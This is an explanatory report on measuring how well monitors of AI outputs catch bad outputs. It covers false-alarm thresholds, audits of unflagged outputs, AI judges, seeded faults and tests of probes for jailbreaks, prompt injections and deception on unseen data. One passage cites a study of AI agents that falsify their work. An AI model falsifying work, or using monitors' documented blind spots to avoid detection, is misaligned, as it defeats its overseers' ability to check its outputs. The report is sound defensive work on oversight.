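If a new good output comes from the same source as the other 999, it is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 1,000. The monitor flags it only if it is among the top ten, which has a probability of 1%. With fewer than 99 good outputs, no threshold that ever flags anything can meet the target, because 1 / (n + 1) is above 1%.

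This guarantee is an average over all the samples of 999 the tester might have drawn. For a little under half of those samples, the threshold's real false-positive rate is above 1%. Schirmer and colleagues also test a stricter method, which keeps the rate below the target with a chosen confidence, such as 95%. With 999 good outputs, an exact binomial calculation allows only four flags instead of nine. This requires a higher threshold, which will usually catch fewer bad outputs.

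In experiments on wrong answers to mathematics problems and on harmful conversations, both methods kept false alarms within the guaranteed limits. But a limit on false alarms doesn't ensure any level of recall. The monitors caught nearly all the bad cases in one set of harmful conversations but fewer than 80% in another, because the scores there were less informative.

Both methods assume that new outputs come from the same distribution as the ones used to set the threshold. A model release can break that assumption, and so can users who learn which requests get through. If the new model's good outputs score slightly higher, the false-positive rate might rise from 1% to 3%. The original result would then hold only for the old model's outputs.

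The guarantee also applies only to the traffic as a whole, not to each kind of output. Pan and colleagues used a similar method to select decision rules with an error rate below 2.5% on the earlier release. On the later release, the selected rules had error rates between 0.4% and 1.0%. But one rule covered more cases by also deciding some in which the criteria conflicted, and its error rate on those was 3.9%. Similarly, a monitor could meet a 1% limit on false alarms overall and still far exceed it on legal answers.

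After a release, a team can quickly reset the threshold that limits false alarms. In the invented organisation, a random sample of 1,000 outputs contains only about five bad ones, so the team could treat the whole sample as good and set the threshold the same day. If the bad outputs score near the top, the threshold will be too high and recall will fall, but the false-positive rate should stay within the limit.

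Guaranteeing recall takes much longer because it requires known bad outputs. The same formula applies, with bad outputs in place of good ones and k as the number missed, so limiting the miss rate to 10% requires at least nine bad outputs. Finding nine by random review would take about 180 hours. The threshold would then have to be low enough to flag all nine, which might also flag a large share of the good outputs.

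## How can missed bad outputs be counted when only flagged ones are reviewed?

A team that reviews only flagged outputs can measure its monitor's precision but not its recall. At the higher threshold, the invented organisation's monitor flags 135 outputs a week, and reviewers find that 35 of them are bad. Nobody reviews the other 9,865. If the team counts all of those as good, recall appears to be 100%. The true figure is 70%, because 15 of the unflagged outputs are also bad.

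Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because an earlier decision determines which cases get a label. It also distorts comparisons between monitors. Suppose a new monitor flags the same 35 bad outputs as the old one, ten of the 15 that the old one missed, and 100 good ones. Its true precision is 31%, compared with 26% for the old monitor. But those ten extra catches are labeled good in the old data, so a test on that data would put the new monitor's precision at 24% and the team would keep the old one.

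Retraining the monitor on the organisation's records can make it miss more bad outputs. After 20 weeks, those records would label about 300 bad outputs as good. If many of these contain a particular kind of invented legal citation, the retrained monitor may score such outputs even lower, and reviewers will be even less likely to see them. The team should leave unreviewed outputs out of the training data or use a method that treats them as unlabeled.

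### How defect prediction finds its misses

Defect prediction can count some of the defects it misses because bugs often surface without a review. The SZZ algorithm traces later bug fixes back to the changes that likely introduced the bugs, so it can identify a defective change that no predictor flagged. But an AI system's wrong answer may never cause a visible failure, and users won't complain about an answer they believe.

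Once developers use a defect predictor, they label flagged and unflagged code changes differently. *A Practical Human Labeling Method for Online Just-in-Time Software Defect Prediction* (Song, Minku and colleagues, 2023) simulated this on 14 open-source projects. When the predictor flagged a change, a simulated developer inspected it and labeled it immediately. An unflagged change was labeled clean after 15 days unless somebody had found a defect in it. If a defect was found later, the predictor trained on the change again with the corrected label.

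Earlier studies delayed every label, as if developers ignored the predictor's warnings. Compared with that approach, labeling flagged changes immediately raised the predictor's score (the geometric mean of its recall on defective changes and its recall on clean ones) by up to 13% in 11 of the 14 projects and lowered it by at most 2% in the others. The improvement was still significant when the simulated developers overlooked 10% of the defects in flagged changes.

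Nobody in this simulation inspects a random sample of unflagged changes, so only later fixes reveal the predictor's misses. Song and colleagues also tried to save effort by having developers inspect a flagged change with probability |2p − 1|, where p is its predicted probability of being defective. A change with a p of 68% has a 36% chance of inspection. This roughly halved the number of lines inspected without a significant loss of accuracy, but developers inspected only 19% to 47% of the defective changes, depending on the project. The researchers could calculate those percentages only because later fixes had supplied labels for the rest.

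They also found that inspecting the flagged changes with the least certain predictions would have trained a better predictor with less effort. They rejected that option because developers would spend more of their time on clean changes and miss more defects. A monitor's review team faces the same choice between catching bad outputs now and learning about the monitor.

### A random audit of unflagged outputs

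To count the misses, a team has to review some unflagged outputs as well, and chance has to decide which ones. If output i has probability qᵢ of entering this audit, then

estimated misses = the sum of 1 / qᵢ over the bad outputs that the audit finds.

Suppose the invented organisation reviews 500 of its 9,865 unflagged outputs, chosen at random. Each has a 5.1% chance of selection, so each bad output found represents about 20 bad outputs in the unflagged set. If reviewers find one, they estimate about 20 misses, which makes estimated recall 35 / (35 + 20) = 64%.

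That estimate is very uncertain because it depends on a single output. The usual exact 95% interval for one bad output in 500 runs from a rate of 0.005% to 1.11%. At the upper limit, a sample of 500 would contain no more than one bad output only 2.5% of the time. At the lower limit, it would contain at least one only 2.5% of the time. Applied to all 9,865 unflagged outputs, the interval runs from under 1 miss to about 110, so recall lies between 24% and 99%. (Reviewers have already seen one miss, which lowers the maximum to 35/36, or 97%.)

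With 15 misses among the unflagged outputs, there is a 46% chance that an audit of 500 finds none. This would not mean that there are none. If p is the share of unflagged outputs that are bad, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)^500, which falls to 5% when p is 0.6%. Up to about 59 misses would therefore remain plausible, and recall could be as low as 37%. (This is a one-sided limit. The two-sided formula used for the first interval would give 73.)

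The width of the interval depends mostly on how many misses the audit finds, so a team whose bad outputs are rare has to combine several weeks of audits to narrow it. If the organisation audited 500 outputs a week for ten weeks and found eight misses, it would estimate 16 misses a week and a recall of 69%, with an interval from 53% to 84%. The audits would take 500 hours in total, and the estimate would be an average over the ten weeks, which is little help if the monitored model changed halfway through.

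### Sampling by risk score

An audit can find more misses for the same effort by concentrating on outputs that scored just below the threshold. Suppose the organisation samples 250 of the 865 highest-scoring unflagged outputs and 250 of the other 9,000. Each bad output found in the first group stands for about 3.5 outputs, and each one found in the second stands for 36. The table gives the typical error (standard deviation) in the estimated number of misses when the true number is 15.

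| Where the misses are | 500 chosen at random from all | 250 from each group |
|---|---|---|
| 12 in the riskier group, 3 in the other | 17 | 12 |
| 3 in the riskier group, 12 in the other | 17 | 21 |

Sampling by score helps if most of the bad outputs the monitor missed scored just below the flagging threshold. If most of them scored very low, sampling by score gives a worse estimate than a simple random sample. The team can't know in advance which is true. It must also give every output some chance of selection, because an audit that never samples the lowest-scoring outputs can't count the misses among them.

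The unequal weights also make the same audit less precise for estimating other things. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Calibrated Decisions at Scale*, sampled by score to check an AI model's answers to yes-or-no questions about Texas police crash reports. Some of their labels counted up to 189 times as much as others. As a result, 2,416 labels were only as informative about the whole collection as 1,265 equally weighted ones.

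### Allowing for review time

Koomullil (2026), in *Counting Under Disagreement*, works out how to sample when some items take longer to read. The study estimates how much of the private grant money given to US universities was for research, based on 121,070 distinct descriptions such as "Cancer research". AI models label all of them and people check a sample. The best chance of checking a description is proportional to

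dollars × √(p(1 − p) / reading cost),

where p is the predicted probability that the grant is for research.

When a team counts rare misses, each output counts once and p is small, so the formula is approximately √(p / minutes). An output with four times the risk then gets twice the chance of selection, and one that takes four times as long to review gets half the chance. Ranking by risk per minute is better for catching bad outputs, but the square root is better for counting misses because it leaves more of the audit for outputs that look safe.

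Koomullil tested such methods by hiding the labels of 651 descriptions that people had already read and revealing only the ones each method selected. One method used 25 labels from a sample weighted by dollars to train a predictor, which then helped choose another 75 descriptions to label. The method's typical error was $1.36 billion, 42% lower than the $2.35 billion error from 100 labels chosen by dollars alone. Both approaches used 100 labels, but they may not take the same number of hours.

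In a separate test that limited reading to 705 words, taking length into account reduced the typical error from $0.96 billion to $0.86 billion by selecting 140 shorter descriptions instead of 94. But nobody timed the readers, and descriptions average only ten words, so the time spent opening each one could matter. If opening a description takes as long as reading ten words, the 140 would take 28% more time than the 94.

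These methods fail when the predicted probabilities are badly wrong. With a predictor that put nearly every probability close to 0 or 1, sampling by predicted error had a typical error of $2.39 billion at 100 labels, compared with $1.31 billion for sampling by dollars. At one label budget, the 95% intervals from sampling by predicted error contained the true total only 46% of the time. The few confident mistakes that entered the sample had enormous weights. Choosing half the sample by dollars alone removed most of the loss in accuracy. An output audit can similarly choose half its sample completely at random, which limits each output's weight to at most twice what it would be in a simple random audit.

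Skipping the audit is also unsafe even when the unreviewed items are probably fine. In another test, Koomullil accepted the AI label wherever it seemed reliable, which covered 98% of the dollars, and had people check only some of the rest. The accepted labels were wrong for 2.6% of the dollars they covered, but the 95% intervals ignored those errors and contained the true total at most 8% of the time.

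### When the labels are wrong

Even a small rate of labeling mistakes can greatly inflate the count of rare misses. Suppose reviewers wrongly call 0.5% of good outputs bad. Across the organisation's 9,850 good unflagged outputs, that would add about 49 false misses to the 15 real ones, and recall would appear to be 35% instead of 70%. To correct this, a second reviewer could check every unflagged output labeled bad. An audit of 500 would produce only about three, which would take 20 minutes to check.

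Bad outputs that reviewers overlook are harder to correct for. If reviewers catch 80% of bad outputs in both the flagged queue and the audit, the estimated recall is still right on average, though the estimated total of bad outputs is too low. But reviewers who know that nearly everything in the audit is good may pay less attention. If they catch 80% of the bad outputs in the flagged queue but only half of those in the audit, a monitor with 70% recall will appear to have 79%. The team should therefore mix the audit into the ordinary queue and hide the monitor's scores from reviewers.

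Errors in the reference labels can also make a monitor seem to need far more review than it does. Rafe and Das calculated what share of the AI model's flags a person would have to check so that at least 90% of the flags accepted without a check were right. They used two sets of reference labels separately: the boxes that police officers had ticked on the crash form, and people's judgments of what the written report said. According to the ticked boxes, a person would need to check essentially every flag for eight of the nine factors compared, such as phone use and fatigue. According to the human judgments, the share was at most 14% for seven of the nine factors, and 0.8% across all 16 questions that people labeled.

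Much of the apparent need for review came from officers describing something in the report without ticking the box for it. When the model raised a flag and the box was blank, people agreed with the model 59% of the time. But the model also made real mistakes. Even going by the human labels, people would have to check 64% of its flags for unworn seat belts and 72% of those for wrong-way driving.

The 0.8% figure also leaves out 49 cases in which the human labelers disagreed or found the report unclear. If the model was wrong in all of them, the figure would rise to 6.9%. The labels describe what the report says, which may differ from what happened in the crash.

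A team that finds many false alarms should recheck a sample of them before attributing them to the monitor. It should also recheck some of the labels that count in the monitor's favor, because correcting only the apparent false alarms can raise the monitor's score but not lower it.

Sometimes reviewers disagree because the question has no clear answer. The three people who read the grant descriptions for Koomullil agreed in 77% of cases on whether a grant was for research. Depending on whose labels the study used, the total ranged from $10.1 billion to $14.0 billion, a spread 2.7 times as wide as the sampling interval. Reading more descriptions would have narrowed the interval but not the disagreement. A team in this position should report recall separately under each reviewer's labels, or define a bad output more precisely and relabel the sample.

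### What AI judges can and cannot show

An AI judge, a model that labels outputs in place of a person, can label every output the monitor passed. Some judges are accurate enough to be useful. On the crash reports, Rafe and Das found that Claude Fable 5.1 had 98% recall and 96% precision against the human labels, while GPT-5.6 Sol had 81% recall and 97% precision.

Even the better of these judges would overstate the number of misses if nobody checked its labels. Its precision implies that it wrongly labeled about 0.12% of the negative cases. If its error rates were the same on the organisation's unflagged outputs, it would report about 26 misses, but 11 of them would be good outputs. The team could subtract the expected number of false misses, but it would need a very precise estimate of the judge's false-positive rate. People would have to label about 18,000 outputs to estimate that rate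 to within 0.05 percentage points, or five misses a week.

A better use of the judge is to select outputs for people to review. Suppose a judge picks out 60 of the 9,865 unflagged outputs, and reviewers spend six hours on them and confirm that 11 are bad. The monitor's recall is then at most 35/46, or 76%. The team still has no better idea of how low recall might be, because the monitor and the judge may both have missed other bad outputs. If a random audit of 500 of the remaining 9,805 finds none, those 9,805 could still plausibly include up to about 59 misses, and recall could be as low as 33%.

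Different models often make the same mistakes, which limits the benefit of adding more judges. The three language models that Koomullil used all disagreed with the human label on the same 3.8% of the sampled descriptions. If their errors had been independent, all three would have disagreed with it on only 0.2%.

When people label a random sample, they can correct an AI judge's bias. The corrected count is

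the judge's count + the sum of (human label − judge's label) / qᵢ over the sample,

where a label is 1 for bad and 0 for good. In the grant study, eight ways of using the machine labels gave totals from $12.5 billion to $15.0 billion before this correction and from $13.4 billion to $13.8 billion after it. But the correction is only as good as the human sample. If the judge overlooks four bad outputs a week, an audit of 500 will usually contain none of them, so the corrected count will usually leave them out.

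### What seeded bad outputs can and cannot show

A team can also seed its traffic with outputs it knows to be bad and count how many the monitor flags. This makes up for the shortage of bad cases. If the monitor flags 80 of 100 seeded outputs, its recall on that kind of output is between 71% and 87%, a much narrower range than the audit gave. If the flagged outputs go into the ordinary review queue, the team also learns how many the reviewers catch.

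Seeding can't estimate how many real bad outputs the monitor misses, because someone has to think of each kind of fault in advance. Suppose the monitor catches 80% of bad outputs of the kinds the team seeded and 20% of all others. If 60% of real bad outputs are of the seeded kinds, the monitor's true recall is 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 20% = 56%, while the estimate from seeding would be 80%.

Seeded outputs are most useful for checking that an update hasn't made the monitor worse at detecting faults it used to catch. The team can add new kinds of fault as audits uncover them. The seeded outputs should have no distinctive style that a monitor could detect, and none of them should reach users.

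### Counting the audit as review effort

Auditing 500 outputs takes the organisation 50 hours, compared with about 13.5 for reviewing the flagged ones. With the audit included, the monitor saves 94% of the effort of reviewing everything, instead of 99%. Seeding also adds review time, since 80 flagged seeds take 8 hours to review.

The audit also uses time that could go toward catching bad outputs. In 50 hours, it finds 0.8 of them on average, whereas switching to the lower threshold would take 41 more hours of review and catch ten more. Spending 50 hours to measure recall may be worthwhile if a team might replace the monitor or is about to let the AI system do something riskier. If no plausible result would change what the team does, a small audit is enough.

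If the organisation audited 50 outputs a week, which would take 5 hours, it would need about two years to find eight misses, so it couldn't estimate recall with any precision. But it would probably notice if the monitor broke down. If the number of misses jumped from 15 to 500 a week, the audit would have a 93% chance of finding at least one in the first week. A rise from 15 to 30 could go unnoticed for months. One reasonable plan is to run a large audit after each new model release and a small one in other weeks.

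Review time also depends on how narrow the question is. The people who labeled the crash reports took a median of 7.4 seconds per judgment, because they only had to say whether a short report mentioned a particular thing. At that speed, 500 judgments take about an hour. An organisation may need far less time to check for a specific fault, such as a missing safety warning, than to check whether outputs are bad in any way.

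## Does a monitor work on models, tasks and organisations it was not trained on?

An organisation that has just bought a monitor usually has no labeled outputs of its own, so the monitor was trained entirely on other people's data. Software projects have the same problem with defect predictors. Zimmermann's *Cross-project defect prediction* explains that a predictor may need to be trained on other projects because a new project has no history of defects, and an older one may have too few records or unreliable ones. A cross-project test checks whether this works by training a predictor on some projects and testing it on another that supplied none of the training data.

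### Two studies that seem to disagree

In 2009, Zimmermann and four colleagues ran a large test of this kind on 28 data sets from 12 systems, including Firefox, Internet Explorer and the Windows kernel. For each of 622 pairs, they trained a defect predictor on one data set and tested it on the other. They counted a pair as a success if precision, recall and accuracy were all above 75%. Only 21 pairs (3.4%) succeeded. Average precision was 37%, according to Herbold's *A systematic mapping study on cross-project defect prediction* (2017).

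Predictors didn't always transfer between similar projects. One trained on Firefox had 76% precision and 88% recall on Internet Explorer, which is also a browser. One trained on Internet Explorer had 54% precision and only 4% recall on Firefox.

However, the 75% rule was strict. Zimmermann also lists six predictors from earlier research that predicted defects in the same project they were trained on. Only two of the six had both precision and recall above 75%. Some of the 601 failed pairs may therefore have involved predictors that would also have failed on their own projects.

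Rahman, Posnett and Devanbu (2012) reached a more favorable conclusion with 38 versions of nine projects. According to Herbold's mapping study, predictors trained on other projects had lower F1 and AUROC than predictors trained on earlier versions of the same project. But the two did not differ significantly in the area under the curve of defects found against lines read. *An Empirical Study on Software Defect Prediction with a Simplified Metric Set* (2014) adds that the cross-project predictors did much better than random order on this measure.

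Both results can be true because Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether a predictor's flags would be accurate at a fixed cutoff, while the curve depends only on the order in which the predictor puts files. For example, if all of a predictor's scores are too high for the new project, it can fail their test and still put the files in a useful order.

The cutoff can't be the whole explanation, because the cross-project predictors were worse on AUROC, which doesn't use one either. They were also worse when Rahman and colleagues measured effort in files instead of lines. The local predictors apparently found more defective files per file opened but not per line read, which would happen if they ranked large files higher. If opening each file takes time, the local predictors would regain some of their advantage. Like Popt, the area averages over every budget, so it could hide a difference at small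 budgets.

How well a predictor works on a new project depends heavily on which projects it was trained on. Z. He and colleagues (2012), whose results are also in Herbold's mapping study, trained predictors on one, two or three data sets at a time and tested them on 34 releases. Only 2.5% of the combinations reached 70% recall and 50% precision. For 18 of the 34 releases, at least one combination did, but a team without labels can't tell which one.

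### When treating everything as defective wins

*Benchmarking cross-project defect prediction approaches with costs metrics* (Herbold, 2018) tested 26 cross-project methods on 67 software products. On average across the three measures that took cost into account, no method beat a rule that treats every file as defective.

One of the measures sets a price on missed defects:

cost per file = (false alarms + 15 × missed defects) / number of files.

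The 15 comes from research that put the cost of a defect after release at 15 to 50 times the cost of extra review. On this measure, the rule cost 0.53 per file in the larger of two collections and 0.72 in the smaller. The best trained method, which its designers had built to treat a miss as 15 times as bad as a false alarm, cost 1.30 and 0.82. (It still ranked slightly above the rule in the smaller collection, because the ranking compared methods project by project instead of by average cost.)

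How much does this depend on the number 15? As with the upper bound in Herbold's cost model, a predictor is cheaper than reviewing everything only if a miss costs less than a certain amount. If C is the cost of a miss, counted in reviews, and π, R and F are the base rate, recall and false-positive rate, the condition on this measure is

C < (1 − π)(1 − F) / (π(1 − R)).

About 34% of the files in the larger collection were defective. With that many defects, a predictor with 70% recall and a 30% false-positive rate saves effort over reviewing every file only if a miss counts as less than about 4.5 reviews. If a miss counts as 15 reviews, even a predictor with no false alarms would need 87% recall to save effort.

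The answer is very different when bad outputs are rare. At the invented organisation's higher threshold, the monitor is cheaper than full review unless a miss costs more than about 657 reviews, or $3,300 at $5 per review. At Herbold's price of 15 reviews per miss, the monitor would cost the equivalent of 325 reviews a week and no review would cost 750. Full review, which won on the benchmark, would be the most expensive option at 9,950.

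The other two measures, the share of defects found in the first 20% of the code and the area under the effort curve, don't penalise misses. The rule did well on them because treating every file as defective puts all files in a tie, and Herbold broke ties by size, smallest first. This made the rule identical to the smallest-first ranking. It found 34% of the defects in the larger collection and 32% in the smaller with 20% of the code, but the measure didn't account for the many files a reviewer would have to open.

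Herbold found almost no correlation (−0.047) between the ranking of methods by cost and a ranking based on four ordinary measures, including AUROC and F1. In an earlier benchmark of 24 methods, *A Comparative Study to Benchmark Cross-project Defect Prediction Approaches*, Herbold, Trautsch and Grabowski had found that a 2009 method for rescaling each project's data performed best. When a miss was counted as equal to 15 reviews, that method's cost on the larger collection was 5.5 times the cost of treating everything as defective, and on the smaller collection it was twice as much.

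Herbold suspects that the two kinds of measure did not correlate because all the methods were too inaccurate, and that more accurate predictors might rank similarly on both. Only six of the 26 methods were originally evaluated with any measure of effort or cost.

### Ranking, threshold and base rate

A monitor can do badly in a new organisation because it ranks outputs less accurately there, because its threshold no longer suits the scores, or because bad outputs are rarer. Suppose the invented organisation's monitor, set to its higher threshold, is used in a second organisation that also produces 10,000 outputs a week. This table shows the effect of changing one of these factors at a time.

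| What differs | Recall | False-positive rate | Flags a week | Precision | Review time per bad output found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% | 1% | 135 | 26% | 23 minutes |
| Base rate is 0.05% | 70% | 1% | 103 | 3% | 3 hours |
| All scores are higher | 90% | 5% | 543 | 8% | 72 minutes |
| Ranking is worse | 20% | 1% | 110 | 9% | 66 minutes |

The monitor is as accurate at the second organisation as before, but the base rate there is 0.05% instead of 0.5%, so only five outputs a week are bad. The monitor flags 3.5 of them on average, along with 100 good ones. The organisation has to decide whether catching each bad output is worth three hours of review.

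If all scores are higher, the monitor may still rank outputs well, and raising the threshold will fix the problem. Something like this may have happened in a 2009 study by Turhan and colleagues, which Herbold's mapping study also covers. On NASA data, predictors trained on the same project had a median recall of 75% and a false-positive rate of 29%. For predictors trained on all the other projects, the figures were 97% and 64%. A predictor trained on the same project might have produced similar figures with a lower threshold.

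*A Systematic Literature Review and Meta-analysis on Cross Project Defect Prediction* (Hosseini, Turhan and Gunarathna, 2017) reviewed 30 studies and found that methods for adapting data from other projects tended to raise recall and lower precision. Lowering the threshold for flagging an item usually has the same effect, so a tester should compare these methods at equal review effort before concluding that they improve the ranking.

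Part of the difficulty is that the same measurement can mean different things in different projects. A 500-line file may be long in one project and normal in another. *Defect Prediction as a Multi-Objective Optimization Problem* (Canfora, De Lucia and colleagues, 2015) therefore converts each measurement to the number of standard deviations from that project's average, which needs no labels. A team can similarly convert a monitor's scores to percentiles among the team's own outputs, though this has the same drawbacks as any limit on the number of flags.

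If the ranking is worse, no threshold will restore the earlier result, and the team needs a different monitor or new training data. An extreme case is the monitor that ranked split requests well but hidden instructions hardly better than chance.

### Leaving out whole groups

A test that holds out random outputs can't detect these failures, because the training data contains outputs from the same models, tasks and customers. The tester should instead leave out a whole group at a time:

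1. Record which model wrote each output, what type of task it was for, which organisation it came from and what language it is in.
2. Choose one group, such as all models from one developer. Remove its outputs, and near-copies of them, from the training data and from any data used to choose the monitor's instructions or threshold.
3. Score the group's outputs with the threshold chosen on the other groups, and record the false-positive rate. If it is far from the target, the threshold has failed to transfer.
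4. Reset the threshold on half of the group's good outputs. Check the false-positive rate on the other half, and record recall. If recall is low, the ranking has failed to transfer.
5. Calculate precision and review hours at the base rate expected in real use.
6. Put the group back, leave out the next one, and repeat.

The tester should run this test separately for model families, task types, organisations and languages, since a monitor may work on a new language but not on a new task. Leaving out only a developer's newest model makes the test too easy if the developer's older models stay in the training data.

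The fourth step splits the good outputs because choosing a threshold on the same data used to measure false alarms makes a monitor look better than it is. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) tests detectors of prompt injections (instructions that an attacker hides in material an AI agent reads) on new kinds of attack. It chooses its thresholds on the same data it uses to measure false alarms, and acknowledges that this favors the detectors. Choosing among monitors can cause a similar problem. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) trains probes on true and false statements and tests them on ten other data sets about deception. It selects one probe for general use with 50 samples from each of three data sets, which it keeps out of the final test. It also reports the probe that performed best on each data set. Those results show what an ideal choice could achieve, but a new customer couldn't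 make that choice without labels.

Results should include the worst group as well as the average. A monitor with 90% recall on nine task types and 10% on the tenth averages 82%, but a customer who needs the tenth will find it nearly useless. The worst group's score is also partly chance. If true recall is 70% in each of ten groups and each has 20 bad outputs, the lowest measured recall will typically be about 54%. The tester should report a margin of error for each group and collect more bad outputs from the worst one before drawing conclusions.

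### Results on unseen data sets

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) tests probes that detect jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safety training), prompt injections and other harmful requests. The benchmark has about 105,000 prompts from public data sets, which Fomin sorted into 17 groups. With ordinary cross-validation, a probe on the model Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996. When the probe was trained on all but one group and tested on the group left out, AUROC was 0.912. Across four models, the drop was between 8.0 and 16.5 percentage points.

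Eleven of the data sets contain only malicious or only harmless prompts, so each one measures either recall or the false-positive rate. This table summarizes the results for the Llama-3.1-8B probe at one fixed threshold.

| | Average | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall on six malicious data sets | 73% | 99% | 43% |
| False-positive rate on five harmless data sets | 6.5% | 0.4% | 17% |

The false-positive rate was 0.4% on a set of written instructions and 17% on company emails. In the invented organisation, these rates would produce 40 and about 1,700 false alarms a week. Results also depended on the model whose activations the probe read. On the data set where the Llama-3.1-8B probe caught 99% of attacks, a probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none.

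In such a benchmark, a probe can do well by recognizing which data set a prompt comes from. If every email in the training data is harmless, the probe can learn that emails are harmless. Fomin trained another classifier to name a prompt's data set from the same activations, and it was right 89% of the time. Recognizing the data set can't explain everything, though, because accuracy also fell from 94.5% to 69.1% on a data set that was half malicious. Removing the features that seemed to identify data sets hardly changed the result, and seven methods for improving performance on new data changed accuracy by less than two percentage points in either direction.

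Leaving a topic out of the training data seems to be an easier test. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) removes risk topics from a classifier's training data and tests the classifier on them. Accuracy dropped noticeably only for copyright violations, to 62%. However, the training data still included prompts on other topics from the same collection, so the classifier had already been trained on the collection's style.

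In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested whether thresholds set on one group of prompts work on another. They set thresholds for several jailbreak detectors so that each would flag 5% of harmless prompts from a curated collection, then applied those thresholds to harmless prompts from real chatbot users. One detector's false-positive rate rose to between 12% and 27%, depending on the model it ran on. At 27%, the invented organisation would spend about 270 hours a week reviewing false alarms instead of 50. They set each threshold on only 200 prompts, but this probably doesn't explain the rise, because chance would usually move the rate by only a percentage point or two in a sample that size.

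With thresholds reset on real users' prompts, false alarms came closer to the target, but some detectors with a high AUROC missed most attacks of certain kinds. Changing a detector's reference examples to catch more of one kind of attack could make it catch fewer of another. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore recommend reporting recall for each kind of attack at a low false-positive rate.

*Gate AI* (2026) describes a simple way to measure how well a threshold transfers between sources of data. The tester picks a false-positive rate, such as 1%, and finds the threshold that gives that rate on each source. If these thresholds are close together, one threshold can serve all the sources.

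### Probes and new models

A probe trained on one model can't be used directly on another, because the models' activations differ. One solution is to run old transcripts through the new model and train a new probe on the resulting activations. *Telling FIBS* (2026) does this with 163,016 transcripts labeled for deliberate falsehoods. For most of the models it tests, other models wrote all the transcripts. Most of the transcripts are artificial, so the new probe still needs to be tested on the new model's own outputs.

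Another solution is to have a second model read the first one's records, which works even if the first model's activations are unavailable. *AgentDecept* (2026) replays agent records from Gemini through GLM-4.7-Flash and applies a probe to GLM's activations. The probe detected falsified work with an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught only 57% of the records containing falsified work at a 2% false-positive rate and 19% at 1%.

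Those false-positive rates are per conversation turn, and an agent's record can have many turns. If false alarms on different turns were independent, a monitor with a 2% rate per turn would flag about a third of good 20-turn records. A team that reviews whole records should measure the rate per record.

### How much local data does a new team need?

A new team, like one whose AI model has just changed, can reset a threshold using only good outputs. Suppose it aims for a false-positive rate of 1% and uses the conformal rule from the previous section but one. How close it gets depends on the number of good outputs in its sample:

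| Good outputs in the sample | Real false-positive rate (95% range) | False alarms a week |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.1% to 2.8% | 12 to 274 |
| 1,000 | 0.5% to 1.7% | 48 to 170 |
| 5,000 | 0.7% to 1.3% | 74 to 129 |

One or two hundred outputs are too few for a 1% target, and a thousand is a reasonable minimum. The team needs a separate sample for each kind of output that gets its own threshold.

Reviewers don't have to check the whole sample. With 5,000 good outputs, the rule sets the threshold at the 50th-highest score among them, so reviewers can start with the highest-scoring output and work down until they reach the 50th good one. In the invented organisation, they would also review about 17 bad outputs, for a total of about 67 reviews, which would take less than seven hours.

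A new team needs bad outputs from its own deployment to check how well the monitor ranks them. If 0.05% of outputs are bad, random review finds one every 200 hours on average. The team may have a suitable threshold within a week but not know for months how many bad outputs the monitor misses. Until then, the safest assumption is that recall will match the worst result from the leave-one-out tests, not the average.

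A team that has a few bad outputs from its own setting can retrain a monitor on them. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, used one to ten bad examples to train probes that detect spam and dishonest answers. Using hundreds or thousands of good examples, rather than equal numbers of good and bad, raised recall at a 1% false-positive rate by 9 percentage points for spam and 3 for dishonesty, averaged over the five best probes. Adding one example written by a language model for each real one helped about as much as doubling the real examples, but adding 10 or 20 for each real one worked less well.

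The extra good examples lowered the spam probes' recall by 3 percentage points on text messages, which were not in the training data. Spam is easy for a language model to recognize, so detecting subtle misconduct by an AI agent may require more bad examples than detecting spam does.

### A general language model as the baseline

An organisation without labels can also describe what counts as a bad output and ask a general language model to score each one. A specialized monitor trained on other organisations' data should have to beat this baseline, just as a trained defect predictor should have to beat sorting by size.

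How well a model detects prompt injections can depend on its instructions. Fomin tested Llama-3.1-8B with four versions of the instructions. It caught 11% of injections with one version and 93% with another, but its false-positive rate rose from 1.4% to 18.9%. At a false-positive rate of 3.5%, the best practical version caught 46%, compared with 68% for the probe on the same model. The probe did worse than LlamaGuard, a model trained to detect openly harmful requests, when tested on such requests. It caught 65% with a 3.7% false-positive rate, while LlamaGuard caught 97% with a 3.0% rate.

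Llama-3.1-8B is small and far behind the best models available in late 2026, so beating it doesn't show that a probe would beat the stronger general models that customers could use. A fair comparison gives both monitors the same context, the same local labels and the same number of review hours. The tester should also choose the general model's instructions before seeing the test results.

Running costs also matter. If a general model costs 10 cents per output and a probe a tenth of a cent, the general model costs the invented organisation $990 more a week. With review at $50 an hour, the general model would have to save about 20 more hours of review a week than the probe, or catch enough additional bad outputs, to justify the expense.

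## Have monitors saved review effort in actual use?

Most published savings are simulated. A researcher takes past items that are already labelled, ranks them, and counts the faults a reviewer would reach within a budget. This assumes that reviewers follow the ranking and recognize every fault they open. For the invented organisation, a simulation at the higher threshold would show reviewers finding 35 bad outputs in about 13 hours a week. If the bad outputs are spread evenly through the flags, reviewers who stop halfway and miss a fifth of the bad outputs they open would find 14.

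Measuring how much review effort a monitor saves requires comparing reviewers who use it with reviewers who don't, on both the hours they spend and the faults they miss. Studies at Google, Alibaba and Meta have each made part of this comparison.

### Do people work through a ranked list?

Some debugging tools rank the lines of a failing program by how likely each is to contain the fault. *How Helpful Are Automated Debugging Tools?* points out that the usual way of scoring these rankings depends on assumptions about how developers use them. *Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?* (Parnin and Orso, 2011) tested such assumptions on 34 students, who looked for two bugs in two small programs with and without a ranked list. The students often jumped around the list instead of reading it in order. Moving the faulty line up or down the list made no clear difference to their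 success, and seeing the line often wasn't enough for them to understand the bug.

The programs totaled only about 6,800 lines, and the ranking method dated from 2002, so professionals with a better tool might do better. But the students knew that each program had a fault. Someone reviewing AI outputs doesn't know whether any of the next ten flags will reveal a fault, so they have less reason to keep going.

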